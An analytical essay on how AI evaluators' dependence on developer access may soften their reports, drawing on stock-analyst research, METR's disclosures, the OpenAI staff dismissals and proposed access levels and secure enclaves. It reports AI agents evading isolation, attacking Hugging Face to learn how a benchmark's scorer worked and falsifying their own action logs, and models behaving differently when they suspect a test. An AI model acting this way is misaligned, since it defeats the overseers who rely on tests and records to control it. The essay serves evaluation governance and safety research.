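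Private communication with management still mattered to the analysts surveyed by Brown, Call and colleagues (2013), who received 365 responses from the 3,341 analysts they contacted. Respondents rated it as more useful for their forecasts and recommendations than their own primary research or a company's recent financial reports. They also said that issuing a forecast or recommendation well below those of other analysts often raised their credibility with investors, which gave them an incentive to be candid despite the value of private contact.

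### What equal disclosure cost

Critics of the rule had warned that companies unsure what counted as important would stop talking to analysts altogether. In response, the SEC narrowed the rule before adopting it, for example by limiting which employees it covered.

Some of the feared loss did occur. Armando Gomes, Gary Gorton and Leonardo Madureira reported in 2007 that analysts shifted their attention away from small companies after the reform, and that these companies' cost of raising capital rose. The damage was greater for companies with complex information to communicate, which suggests that public announcements did not fully replace private conversation.

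Research about large companies may therefore have become less biased, while investors received less research of any kind about small ones. That tradeoff might still be worthwhile, but people who measure only bias would miss the loss of research on small companies.

### What carries over to AI testing

The analysts' experience supports the worry about access dependence. Managers had information that analysts needed, and many analysts seem to have shaded their forecasts to get it. The measured effects did not depend on banking fees, so refusing developers' money may not be enough to protect an AI evaluator.

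The studies also suggest that rules against the most obvious favours tend to leave subtler ones in place. A developer that promised equal access to every evaluator could still answer some evaluators' questions faster or give them more testing time. Anyone checking such a promise should look at testing hours, usage limits and response times as well as who has access.

Two differences make the pressure on AI evaluators stronger than it was on analysts. An analyst who lost a company's favour could keep working from its published accounts, while an evaluator without permission usually can't test an unreleased model. Investors also have money at stake and will reward an analyst who warns them early, whereas most readers of an AI evaluation pay nothing for it.

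Bias is much harder to measure in AI evaluations. Ke and Yu could compare hundreds of thousands of forecasts with reported earnings, but METR's list contained fifteen model evaluation reports from three and a half years. Many evaluation findings also cannot be checked against a later figure. If evaluators judge the risk of catastrophe to be low and no catastrophe follows, their judgement may have been sound or lucky.

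Evaluators could make part of their work easier to check by including forecasts that can soon be tested, such as the chance that outsiders will bypass a particular safeguard within three months of release. Suppose an evaluator gives a 10% chance for each of forty safeguards, and outsiders bypass twelve instead of the expected four. The evaluator underestimated the risk, perhaps only because of inexperience. If it made no such error about developers whose access it did not need, dependence on access would become a more likely cause. The evaluator would also have to record any safeguard that the developer strengthened after reading the report, because the repair could make a sound warning look wrong.

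Equal disclosure is harder to copy for AI models. The SEC could require companies to publish what they told analysts because a sales figure does little harm once everyone has it, but a developer can't safely publish a helpful-only model or instructions for defeating its safeguards. Regulation Fair Disclosure does let companies share secrets with people who agree to keep them confidential, but an evaluator must also be free to publish its conclusions.

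The old exception for credit rating agencies came closest to that arrangement. The agencies could receive confidential information as long as they used it only to produce ratings and published those ratings. In 2000 the SEC justified this by citing their "mission of public disclosure", and said it knew of no selective disclosure involving them. Ten years later, after the financial crisis showed how lenient some ratings had been, Congress ordered the SEC to remove the exception. The agencies had published their ratings as required, but investors could not see the confidential information behind them.

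## What AI evaluators have said and what has happened to them

There are no later figures to check AI evaluators' reports against, so the direct evidence is what evaluators have said about their own work and what happened after some of them criticised a developer. Most of this evidence concerns METR, which has described its dealings with companies in some detail.

### METR's account of its own restraint

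In its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR described how it ran its pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their non-public information it could disclose, METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public text, and METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

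METR also wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and that its need for strong working relationships with companies had affected the result. It disclosed four concessions:

- Companies could leave the pilot silently.
- METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions.
- It left out some unflattering claims.
- It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

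METR attributed the silent exit and the high bar directly to its working relationships. It said it also left out the unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. It still stood by its claims and conclusions.

This is strong evidence that access dependence affects how an evaluator works, because METR was describing its own decisions and had no obvious reason to invent an admission that could damage its reputation. But the admission doesn't establish that METR softened a finding, since a careful author who didn't depend on a company for access would also cut a claim that was hard to defend and irrelevant.

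METR did not say whether it was equally strict with weak claims in the companies' favour, and this matters a great deal. Suppose a draft contains ten flattering and ten unflattering claims about a company, all minor and poorly supported. Cutting all twenty would improve the report, but cutting only the unflattering ten would make the company look better, even though each deletion was defensible.

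The redactions raise a similar problem. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. It acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Readers therefore have to trust METR that the missing details would not have changed its conclusions, and they can't judge how worrying those details were.

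Because companies could leave the pilot silently, readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and left. This option may also have affected METR's dealings with the four that stayed, since METR would have lost a large part of its evidence if any of them had left over a disputed redaction. METR did not report any such threat, but an assessor might be careful about which redactions it disputes even without one. However, the four rivals might not have taken part without the option to leave silently.

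Avoiding comparisons also has a drawback, because a regulator deciding where to look first would want to know which company monitored its agents worst. That company's customers and, presumably, its competitors would want to know too, so a company has good reason to refuse to take part in a ranking.

### Testimony from elsewhere in the field

Other testimony is less specific. Brundage and colleagues wrote of implicit pressure on testers. Staff from METR and Apollo Research contributed to the paper, but the passage can't count as testimony from either organisation because Brundage and colleagues state that a listed author does not necessarily endorse every claim. They also recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. The recommendation shows that experts take the selection effect seriously, but not that any company has shopped around.

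Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, was more direct. He told Axios that testers have to stay on the companies' "good side", which supports the view that testers know they depend on the companies' goodwill. The article gives no example of anyone changing a finding. An anonymous survey, like the one of stock analysts, could show how many testers feel this way and how many have acted on it.

METR's president, Chris Painter, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 about the Hugging Face break-in, patterns across the industry, and ways to anticipate future incidents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He told the senators that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what people had observed from AI systems.

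The hearing was awkward for OpenAI. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that an advocacy group had sued the company over the break-in the day before. According to the subcommittee's chairman, Senator Josh Hawley, OpenAI's Sam Altman had declined an invitation to appear. Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Hawley wanted AI developers to face product-liability standards. An evaluator mainly concerned with pleasing OpenAI would probably have stayed away, so Painter's appearance is some evidence against a general reluctance to speak. But a public appearance can't show what an evaluator leaves out of its reports.

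Evaluators also have reasons for caution unrelated to access. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported attacks on some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has long worried about AI catastrophe. An evaluator facing such attacks may tone down a claim to avoid looking alarmist, even if the developer wouldn't have minded it.

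Friendship with a lab's staff could also make evaluators cautious. SE Gyges argues that if METR's staff had to meet the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic. A cautious report may therefore have several causes, and outsiders can rarely tell which one mattered.

### A critical investigation with OpenAI's help

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the best evidence that an evaluator can publish damaging facts about a company while relying on its cooperation. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents began looking for ways to cheat.

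METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR conducted the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked.

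The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents succeeded at least once, though always on a small scale. This is a concern for any company that relies on such records to supervise its agents.

OpenAI helped the investigators a good deal, giving them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and roughly $400,000 worth of free model use. The investigators were originally due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises at the end of July. In their first private report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had constructed the datasets, and the company invited them back for two days to clarify these points and run more experiments. In their second, they noted that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back for another two days and provided a fuller set.

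In this case, criticism led to more access. But the criticism was still private, and better data served OpenAI's own interest in understanding what had happened. It would have been a harder test if the investigators had asked for records that only made the company look worse.

OpenAI also limited what the investigation could cover. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The report therefore covers the agents in great detail but contains much less about whether managers acted responsibly. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, except for a general description of the scope and terms.

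The circumstances made candour easier. OpenAI had disclosed the incident in July, and Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement, according to the experts quoted by Common Dreams. With so many people already asking questions, a bland report would have attracted suspicion. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day as METR, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covered the main points and what the company had still not disclosed. An evaluator that discovers a problem nobody else knows about would have less protection.

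METR acknowledged some restraint even in this report. The investigators knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future, and this affected their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive claims.

In the earlier calculation, V covered only METR's own access, but METR was also worried that other investigators might lose access at other companies if the report made cooperation look like a mistake. An evaluator that cares about the whole field may therefore have a stronger reason for restraint than one that cares only about itself.

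### How much METR held back

METR's two disclosures show that its relationships with companies influenced what it wrote, but not how much. Measuring the influence would require knowing what METR would have written with no relationship to protect. METR itself could only guess at that, because it was concerned about those relationships while drafting.

METR gave OpenAI a private report about Hugging Face that contained over 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty extracts, citing its intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Readers can't tell which of these edits made the report clearer and which made it more favorable to OpenAI, or how many criticisms METR never put in a draft.

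METR's assurance that it stands by its conclusions is some evidence that it does, because the assurance would be risky to give if the companies' staff knew it to be false. But the relationships may have affected the judgement of the people giving it. The assurance also doesn't rule out softened reporting, since an evaluator can sincerely and correctly conclude that risk is low and still move the most worrying evidence to an appendix.

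Readers also cannot rank evaluators by how much criticism they admit to withholding. An evaluator that disclosed dropping two minor criticisms would look worse than one that secretly dropped a whole chapter. If funders or journalists punished the first evaluator for its admission, others would learn to keep quiet about their own concessions.

A month after the report appeared, Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, argued in a personal capacity that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Companies rarely make standardised claims about safety that outsiders could verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. The lack of standard claims and measurements also makes self-censorship harder to detect, because when experts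 can reasonably disagree about how alarming a result is, an evaluator can choose the milder reading without writing anything false.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who work inside a company rely on its employees to tell them which records exist, how to read them and what to ask for next. The events of October 2026 raised the possibility that an employee could lose their job for giving this help.

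*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 1 October *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

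The three posted a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership and individual statements on 8 October. The table gives their own accounts, as reported by Forlini and in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

| Person | Reason the company gave, by their account | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he had communicated with METR. OpenAI told him this orally, without details. | Talking to METR was his job. |
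| Mikita Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak of company secrets. | He never shared intellectual property, and the dismissals were pretextual. |
| Jasmine Wang | She had accessed an executive's email. | OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. |

In the letter, they also denied leaking concerns to *The Information*, a technology news site, about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They urged the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, and let its safety researchers talk openly with external ones. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

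OpenAI rejected this version of events. On 9 October it said that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Kelvin Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press, 2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It also shared with NPR an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss employees for raising concerns.

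OpenAI has not published the specific violations. It may have good reasons, since a detailed account could reveal the information it was trying to protect or lead to a legal dispute with the three. A company that gives evaluators access to its systems also needs employees to follow rules about what they share. If the three ignored those rules, OpenAI had a legitimate complaint, however worthwhile their work with METR was.

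The public record establishes less than either side claims. OpenAI dismissed METR's main technical contact about a month after METR published a critical report. It also dismissed a colleague who had worked on the investigation. The timing suggests retaliation for the report, but that doesn't easily explain Wang's case, because the reason she was given concerned an executive's email. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling of information "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, which seems to concede that this work was part of the complaint. The statement doesn't show whether OpenAI objected to an actual leak, to the way Korbak communicated or to how much he told METR.

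It is also uncertain whether the dismissals have made other employees afraid to help evaluators. The letter describes current staff as afraid to speak, and Wang wrote that anyone at OpenAI who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". The three presumably still hear from former colleagues, but they are parties to the dispute. The reports quote no current employee who describes withholding information from an evaluator.

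The case could have a chilling effect even if the researchers are wrong about why they lost their jobs. An employee who has heard that someone was dismissed over contact with METR, but doesn't know what that person did wrong, can't tell how to stay safe, and the easiest response is to say less. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty without discussing individuals by publishing its rules on what staff may tell evaluators and naming someone who can quickly approve doubtful cases.

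This kind of silence would be especially hard to detect in a published report. An evaluator might be candid and still miss a problem because no one mentioned the relevant dataset. In the Hugging Face investigation, the evaluators needed three visits and several rounds of questions to get reasonably complete data, even though METR described the staff as "very forthcoming".

METR declined to comment on the dismissals when NPR asked. It may not have wanted to offend OpenAI, but it also had a duty of confidentiality and may not have known the facts.

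### METR's access after the August report

So far, the letter's fear that OpenAI would end its work with METR has not come true.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August | METR publishes its Hugging Face report. |
| 12 September | Altman says OpenAI will expand evaluators' access. |
| 30 September | Painter testifies in the Senate. |
| 1 October | News of the dismissals breaks. |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces employee-like access for a METR team. |
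| 22 October | METR publishes a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. |
| November | OpenAI makes agreements with four evaluators, including METR. |

In the October test, according to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents, and found a number of new vulnerabilities. OpenAI may have agreed to that work before the August report appeared, so the November agreement is better evidence that it was willing to keep working with METR. That agreement covered a subject close to the one on which METR had just embarrassed the company.

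Anthropic's decision also suggests that METR's report did not deter other developers from working with it. Anthropic said that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments, and that it was in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluation work. Anthropic's September pledge of deeper access also came after the report was public.

OpenAI's continued cooperation shows only how a developer behaves under close public scrutiny. After July, the company was under pressure from senators, journalists and its own former staff, and dropping the best-known outside investigator of the break-in would have done it serious harm. An evaluator that criticises a less famous failure, with no Senate hearing to follow, might fare differently.

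None of the accounts above documents a developer withdrawing an evaluator's access because of its criticism. This is evidence against developers routinely punishing critics, at least prominent ones, but it doesn't rule out a risk large enough to affect what evaluators write. Suppose each critical report carries a 5% chance of losing access, which in the earlier calculation was enough to stop an evaluator from publishing a finding worth 4. The chance that five such reports would all go unpunished is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Even with a 20% risk per report, it would be about 33%. Evaluators would have to publish 59 critical reports without losing access before a 5% risk could be rejected at the usual 5% significance level.

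The calculation also assumes that everyone would notice a loss of access, which is too generous because a developer can quietly end or reduce it. And if fear of losing access keeps most serious criticism out of reports, developers will rarely have anything to punish.

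## Choosing how much access to ask for

Before negotiating with a developer, an evaluator has to decide how much access it needs. Deeper access lets it answer harder questions, but fewer outsiders can check its answers, and the developer has more access to withdraw if it dislikes the findings.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. AL2 adds to AL1, and AL3 adds to both.

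| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer tells it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read the answers and raw reasoning. Use helpful-only versions and versions saved during training. Switch off safety filters. | Minimal: for example, the model's standing instructions, topics excluded from training, and whether internal tests gave conflicting results | At least 20 working days |
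| AL2, grey-box | Retrain the model on the evaluator's own data. See how likely the model considered each possible next word. | Substantial: for example, how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL3, white-box | Read and change the model's internal states as it works. | Comprehensive: for example, full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days |

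AL1 is already more than many evaluators get, since some have had a week or less. At AL1 an evaluator can show that a model can do something dangerous, because one working cyberattack is enough proof. Showing that a model cannot do it is much harder, because a different prompt might have succeeded. The security burden on the developer is fairly low, although it must protect the helpful-only version and find staff to support the tests. Other evaluators with the same access could repeat the work if the developer kept that version available. The developer's leverage is limited, because the evaluator could run many of its tests on the public product a few weeks later.

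AL2 gives the evaluator a better estimate of the most a model can do. Retraining can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden, and word probabilities give precise results from fewer runs. But the probabilities can also reveal a model's size and design, and the evaluator may discover ways around the safeguards that would help an attacker if they leaked. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today. Some developers let customers retrain their models, so outsiders could repeat part of the work. The developer has more leverage over the evaluator than at AL1, because it can close a private interface that the evaluator's methods depend on.

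At AL3, the evaluator can look for tendencies that never show in the model's answers. This level is the riskiest for the developer, because a skilled outsider could use the internal states to reconstruct parts of the model. The developer can reduce the risk by keeping the model on its own servers and letting the evaluator run experiments there, though this takes some staff time. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) call this arrangement "de facto white-box" access.

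Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. By November, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reported that evaluators did receive direct access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for some high-stakes tests. These evaluators tended to have deep relationships with the developer. Hardly anyone else could repeat their work, which gives the developer a lot of leverage. If developers reserve the deepest access for evaluators they already know well, the selection effect will be strongest where other outsiders are least able to check the results.

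Deeper work also costs more. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit that relies mainly on black-box access and lasts a few weeks to a few months. A longer audit with grey-box access might cost $1 million or more, and one with continuous white-box access might cost several million a year. Evaluators should negotiate time and information together, since a team with five days can make little use of a thousand pages of internal test reports.

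### Working inside the company

Evaluators with employee-like access work inside the company and use some of the tools and information its staff use. They can study the company as well as the model, including whether staff follow the safety rules and how they use unreleased models. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site evaluation the best format but thought it unfeasible at the time.

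*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which a small team carried out over 11 weeks between August and October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined staffing, computing and the performance of released and unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. An outsider could not have seen most of these records. Even so, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so an evaluator offered "employee-like" access should ask which employees' access that means.

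The developer has to give up staff time for interviews and trust the evaluators with research methods that competitors would want. Confidentiality can also limit the evaluator's internal review. METR lets only the researchers directly involved see its most sensitive information, so colleagues who would normally challenge a conclusion may be unable to look at the evidence. The developer has the most leverage at this level of access because nobody outside the company can repeat the work and the evaluator can't continue it elsewhere.

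### Did the model behave well only because it recognised a test?

A model that almost never deceives anyone during testing may be honest, or it may have recognised the test and behaved better than it would with real users. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". How much an evaluator can learn about it depends heavily on their access to the model.

*SayDo* (2026) tested how safely models controlled simulated robots, without any private access to the models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it showed signs of suspecting a test and in 39% of the others. Its suspicion may have made it more careful, but obviously dangerous tasks may also look more like tests and be easier to refuse. In one episode, a model guessed that it was in a test, decided that it was probably expected to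 pour a hazardous substance, and did so. The same method did not work on the closed models. Claude Fable 5.2 provided only summaries of its reasoning, which contained no sign of suspicion, and the GPT models returned reasoning too rarely to tell whether they suspected a test.

**AL1.** With access to a closed model's raw reasoning, an evaluator can count how often the model mentions being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that this count is only a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a UK AISI comparison of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often (2.3% against 11.0%), but when testers asked afterwards, it identified tests far more often (45.5% against 12.5%). An evaluator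 who relied on mentions alone would have concluded that test awareness had fallen.

Evaluators with this level of access sometimes have to say that they can't reach a conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

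At **AL2**, the evaluator can start to test cause and effect. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers removed thoughts about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. So o3 acted covertly less often when its reasoning included thoughts about being tested, though it still did so in many cases. Charnock and colleagues' levels don't mention editing a model's reasoning, but this requires more than ordinary black-box access and fits best at AL2.

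**AL3.** The evaluator can now look for awareness that the model doesn't put into words. One tool is a probe, a small program trained to detect a particular concept in the model's internal states. Using probes and a related tool on its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned its awareness in 0.8%. When the company suppressed the internal signals linked to awareness, a technique called steering, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

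*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a warning that probes can respond to a prompt's format rather than to the model's awareness of being tested. Steering could also change something other than the model's beliefs about testing. Evaluators should therefore check whether several methods agree.

With **employee-like access**, the evaluator can compare test behaviour with records of the same model's real work inside the company, where it had less reason to suspect a test. The evaluator can also ask why the model's mentions of testing declined. The versions saved during training, available from AL1, could show when the decline happened, but the evaluator would need the training records to learn whether the developer had rewarded the model for keeping quiet. The LessWrong post *we need 3rd party training run assessments* says developers cannot prove such claims about training to the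 public because the evidence is too sensitive to release.

| Access | New evidence on the question | What the evaluator could probably publish |
|---|---|---|
| None | Behaviour of public models, with reasoning where available | Everything, including the test itself |
| AL1 | Mentions of testing in a closed model's raw reasoning | Rates, with excerpts if the developer agrees |
| AL2 | Changes in behaviour after edits to the reasoning | Rates before and after, and the general method |
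| AL3 | Signs of unspoken awareness, and behaviour when researchers suppress them | Rates, but probably not details of the internal states |
| Employee-like | Records of real use and of what training rewarded | A conclusion and a general description of the evidence |

The results from o3 and Mythos Preview are public, so even deep experiments can produce figures that a developer is willing to release. But readers can't easily check those figures.

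### The case for deeper access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, uses several of these results to argue that black-box tests can no longer support confident claims about deception. At a minimum, it asks that evaluators be able to see the model's raw reasoning and internal states, retrain it, and test versions with fewer safeguards. It also argues for parity, so that if a developer steers its model to be less aware that it is being tested, outside evaluators can do the same unless the developer can show that they don't need to.

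The demand for parity with the developer is persuasive because the developer has already built the steering tool. Without that tool, outside evaluators may repeat the developer's weaker tests and leave the strongest one to the developer. But evaluators who use the tool have to trust that it works, unless they also have access to the model's internal states to check.

Apollo goes further and says evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects any black-box result. That is a sensible precaution for tests of deception, but the evidence is mixed. *SayDo* found no systematic effect on outcomes overall, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier work in which the effect varied in size and direction between models. Apollo also sells evaluations, so it benefits if developers treat deeper ones as necessary.

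### Testing without the developer

An evaluator can avoid most of this dependence by testing open-weight models, as METR did for its three 2025 reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models. The makers of these models could not have delayed or edited the reports. Anyone who doubts the results can download the same models and repeat the tests.

Open-weight models don't fit neatly into the three levels. Evaluators can retrain them and inspect their internal states, which is possible with closed models only at AL3. But they may have less information about how the developer trained and tested the model than they would at AL1. For the worked question, outsiders could repeat the probing and steering experiments but might never learn whether training had taught the model to hide its suspicions. Outsiders also can't test the model before release or see how the company uses it internally.

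Closed public models give outsiders much less access than open models do, and the developer can still suspend the evaluator's account. Results from open models also don't necessarily carry over to closed ones. If DeepSeek's model behaves more carefully when a prompt looks like a test, that is a reason to check whether Claude or GPT does the same, but it isn't evidence that they do.

Open models are still good for developing methods. Researchers can also build a "model organism", a model trained to have the property they want to study. When writing code, one such model adds a particular kind of note only if it classifies its situation as a test. The notes show how the model has classified its situation, so researchers can use them to check whether a detection method works before asking a developer to let them use it.

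### How much depends on the contract

Whether more access leaves evaluators less free to report what they find depends partly on the terms of access. Suppose a model and its developer have 100 problems worth reporting (this figure and those below are invented).

| Arrangement | Problems found | Share published | Problems the public learns about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model, no agreement | 20 | 95% | 19 |
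| Early access, developer can veto | 35 | 40% | 14 |
| Inside the company, developer can veto | 60 | 30% | 18 |
| Inside the company, firm right to publish | 60 | 60% | 36 |

With these numbers, the evaluator inside the company with firm publication rights tells the public the most, even though it withholds 40% of what it finds. It would still tell the public more than the outsider if it published only a third of its findings. If the company can veto publication, the public learns less from either kind of private access than it would with no agreement.

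A simple count ignores severity, and the insider may find more serious problems than the outsider. It also ignores problems that a developer may fix without the public ever hearing about them, which are a reason to favour access even under a veto. But it also ignores the risk that an insider's incomplete report may reassure people more than it should, because readers assume that someone with so much access would have mentioned anything serious.

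METR's work with Anthropic suggests that an evaluator can have deep access and still disagree openly. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and wrote in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Its criticisms included the sample size and framing of a survey on model use. Anthropic still let METR begin its 11-week assessment in August. METR reviewed the August risk report with access to a private version and extensive other internal data, and again disagreed in part.

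However, the deeper access made METR's conclusions harder for readers to check. In November, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of the key evidence behind them.

A contract can remove a developer's veto over publication, but it can't make an insider's evidence public when that evidence would help competitors. It also can't remove the evaluator's fear of losing the next project unless it covers that project too. There is still a trade-off between deep access and the freedom to speak openly, but it is smaller without a veto.

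Evaluators may not get the terms they want. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that a developer can walk away from a voluntary agreement. If the developer insists on a veto, the evaluator should consider whether it could answer a narrower version of its question from outside. It probably could if it wants to know whether a released model can break into computer networks. An evaluator that wants to know what training rewarded could not, and would have to weigh the value of telling the developer privately what it finds against the risk of lending its name to an incomplete report.

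### One team inside and another outside

Evaluators can also divide their work between studies that depend on special access and studies of public models. Two weeks after METR published its assessment from inside Anthropic, it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests of public models on a closely related subject. Readers can compare the two, and Anthropic could not have stopped the second by withdrawing access to unreleased models.

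The arrangement would be stronger if the two teams belonged to different organisations. When both belong to one evaluator, the inside team could lose its access because of harsh criticism by the outside team. If the inside team's knowledge is confidential, it can't tell the outside team where to look, so the teams would need to agree on shared tests beforehand. For the worked question, both could run the same scenarios, the outside team on the released model and the inside team on the unreleased one with steering. If the outside team found much more deception than the inside team had reported, readers would know that the difference needed explaining.

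### Letting both sides keep secrets

Developers aren't the only ones with something to hide. If a developer sees an evaluator's test questions, they may end up in the training data, even by accident, and future models may recognise the test. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars used clues such as the position of the steering wheel to detect official emissions tests. They argue that evaluations need mutual privacy and define the problem with sets. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator needs to know, and let P_E and R_M be the reverse. There is a mutual privacy problem when

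P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Each side needs something that the other wants to hide. For instance, the evaluator may need to see the model's internal states, while the developer may want to watch the tests to make sure the evaluator stays within the agreed limits.

Evaluators who keep their methods secret from a developer can lose some of its help. After an early audit by METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide much of this help without seeing the tests, by giving evaluators more information or access. They suggest that a trusted intermediary, cryptography or special hardware could protect both sides.

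Trask and colleagues tried the hardware option with a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The procedure works roughly as follows:

1. One side starts the enclave, and the chip issues a signed fingerprint of the software running on it.
2. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed to use.
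3. The developer uploads the model, the evaluator uploads the test, and each approves the other's code, parts of which may stay hidden.
4. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to one or both sides, as agreed.

In the pilot, AVERI tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private questions that no model had processed before. Encryption should add less than 5% to the computing cost, but legal agreements and code review took much more effort.

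The protection was incomplete. AVERI could not confirm that all of Google's code was safe because some of it was proprietary. Google's own services also signed and verified the fingerprint, so AVERI had to place extra trust in the company whose model it was testing. The largest models would need many machines working together, which the team has not tried yet. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that could guarantee to both sides that only the final result gets out.

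The pilot ran a set of test questions and did not examine the model's internal states, so it would not settle the worked question, but it could keep the scenarios out of future training data. An enclave could also send the results only to the evaluator, so that the developer would not know how damaging they were while the evaluator was deciding what to write. The developer would still find out on publication, and could refuse to upload its next model.

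## Agreeing the terms before testing starts

An evaluator can best protect its right to publish before it has found anything. Neither side knows whether the report will be flattering, so they can discuss redactions in general rather than argue over one embarrassing paragraph. Once the evaluator has a damaging finding, the developer has a motive to read every vague clause in its own favour, and the evaluator has already spent weeks on work it might not be able to publish.

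### From secrecy to promises of independence

METR ran its 2023 pilots on GPT-4 and Claude entirely under non-disclosure agreements. According to *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

In November 2025, OpenAI released excerpts from its contracts with testers, who could publish their research only after submitting it for "review and approval in writing". The contracts treated the output of unreleased models, the testers' own work product and the contract terms as confidential, so a tester was not free to tell readers that OpenAI had to approve its report. OpenAI said it checked drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR and Apollo Research both published reports after such checks. One excerpt exempted research results from the publicly available version of a model.

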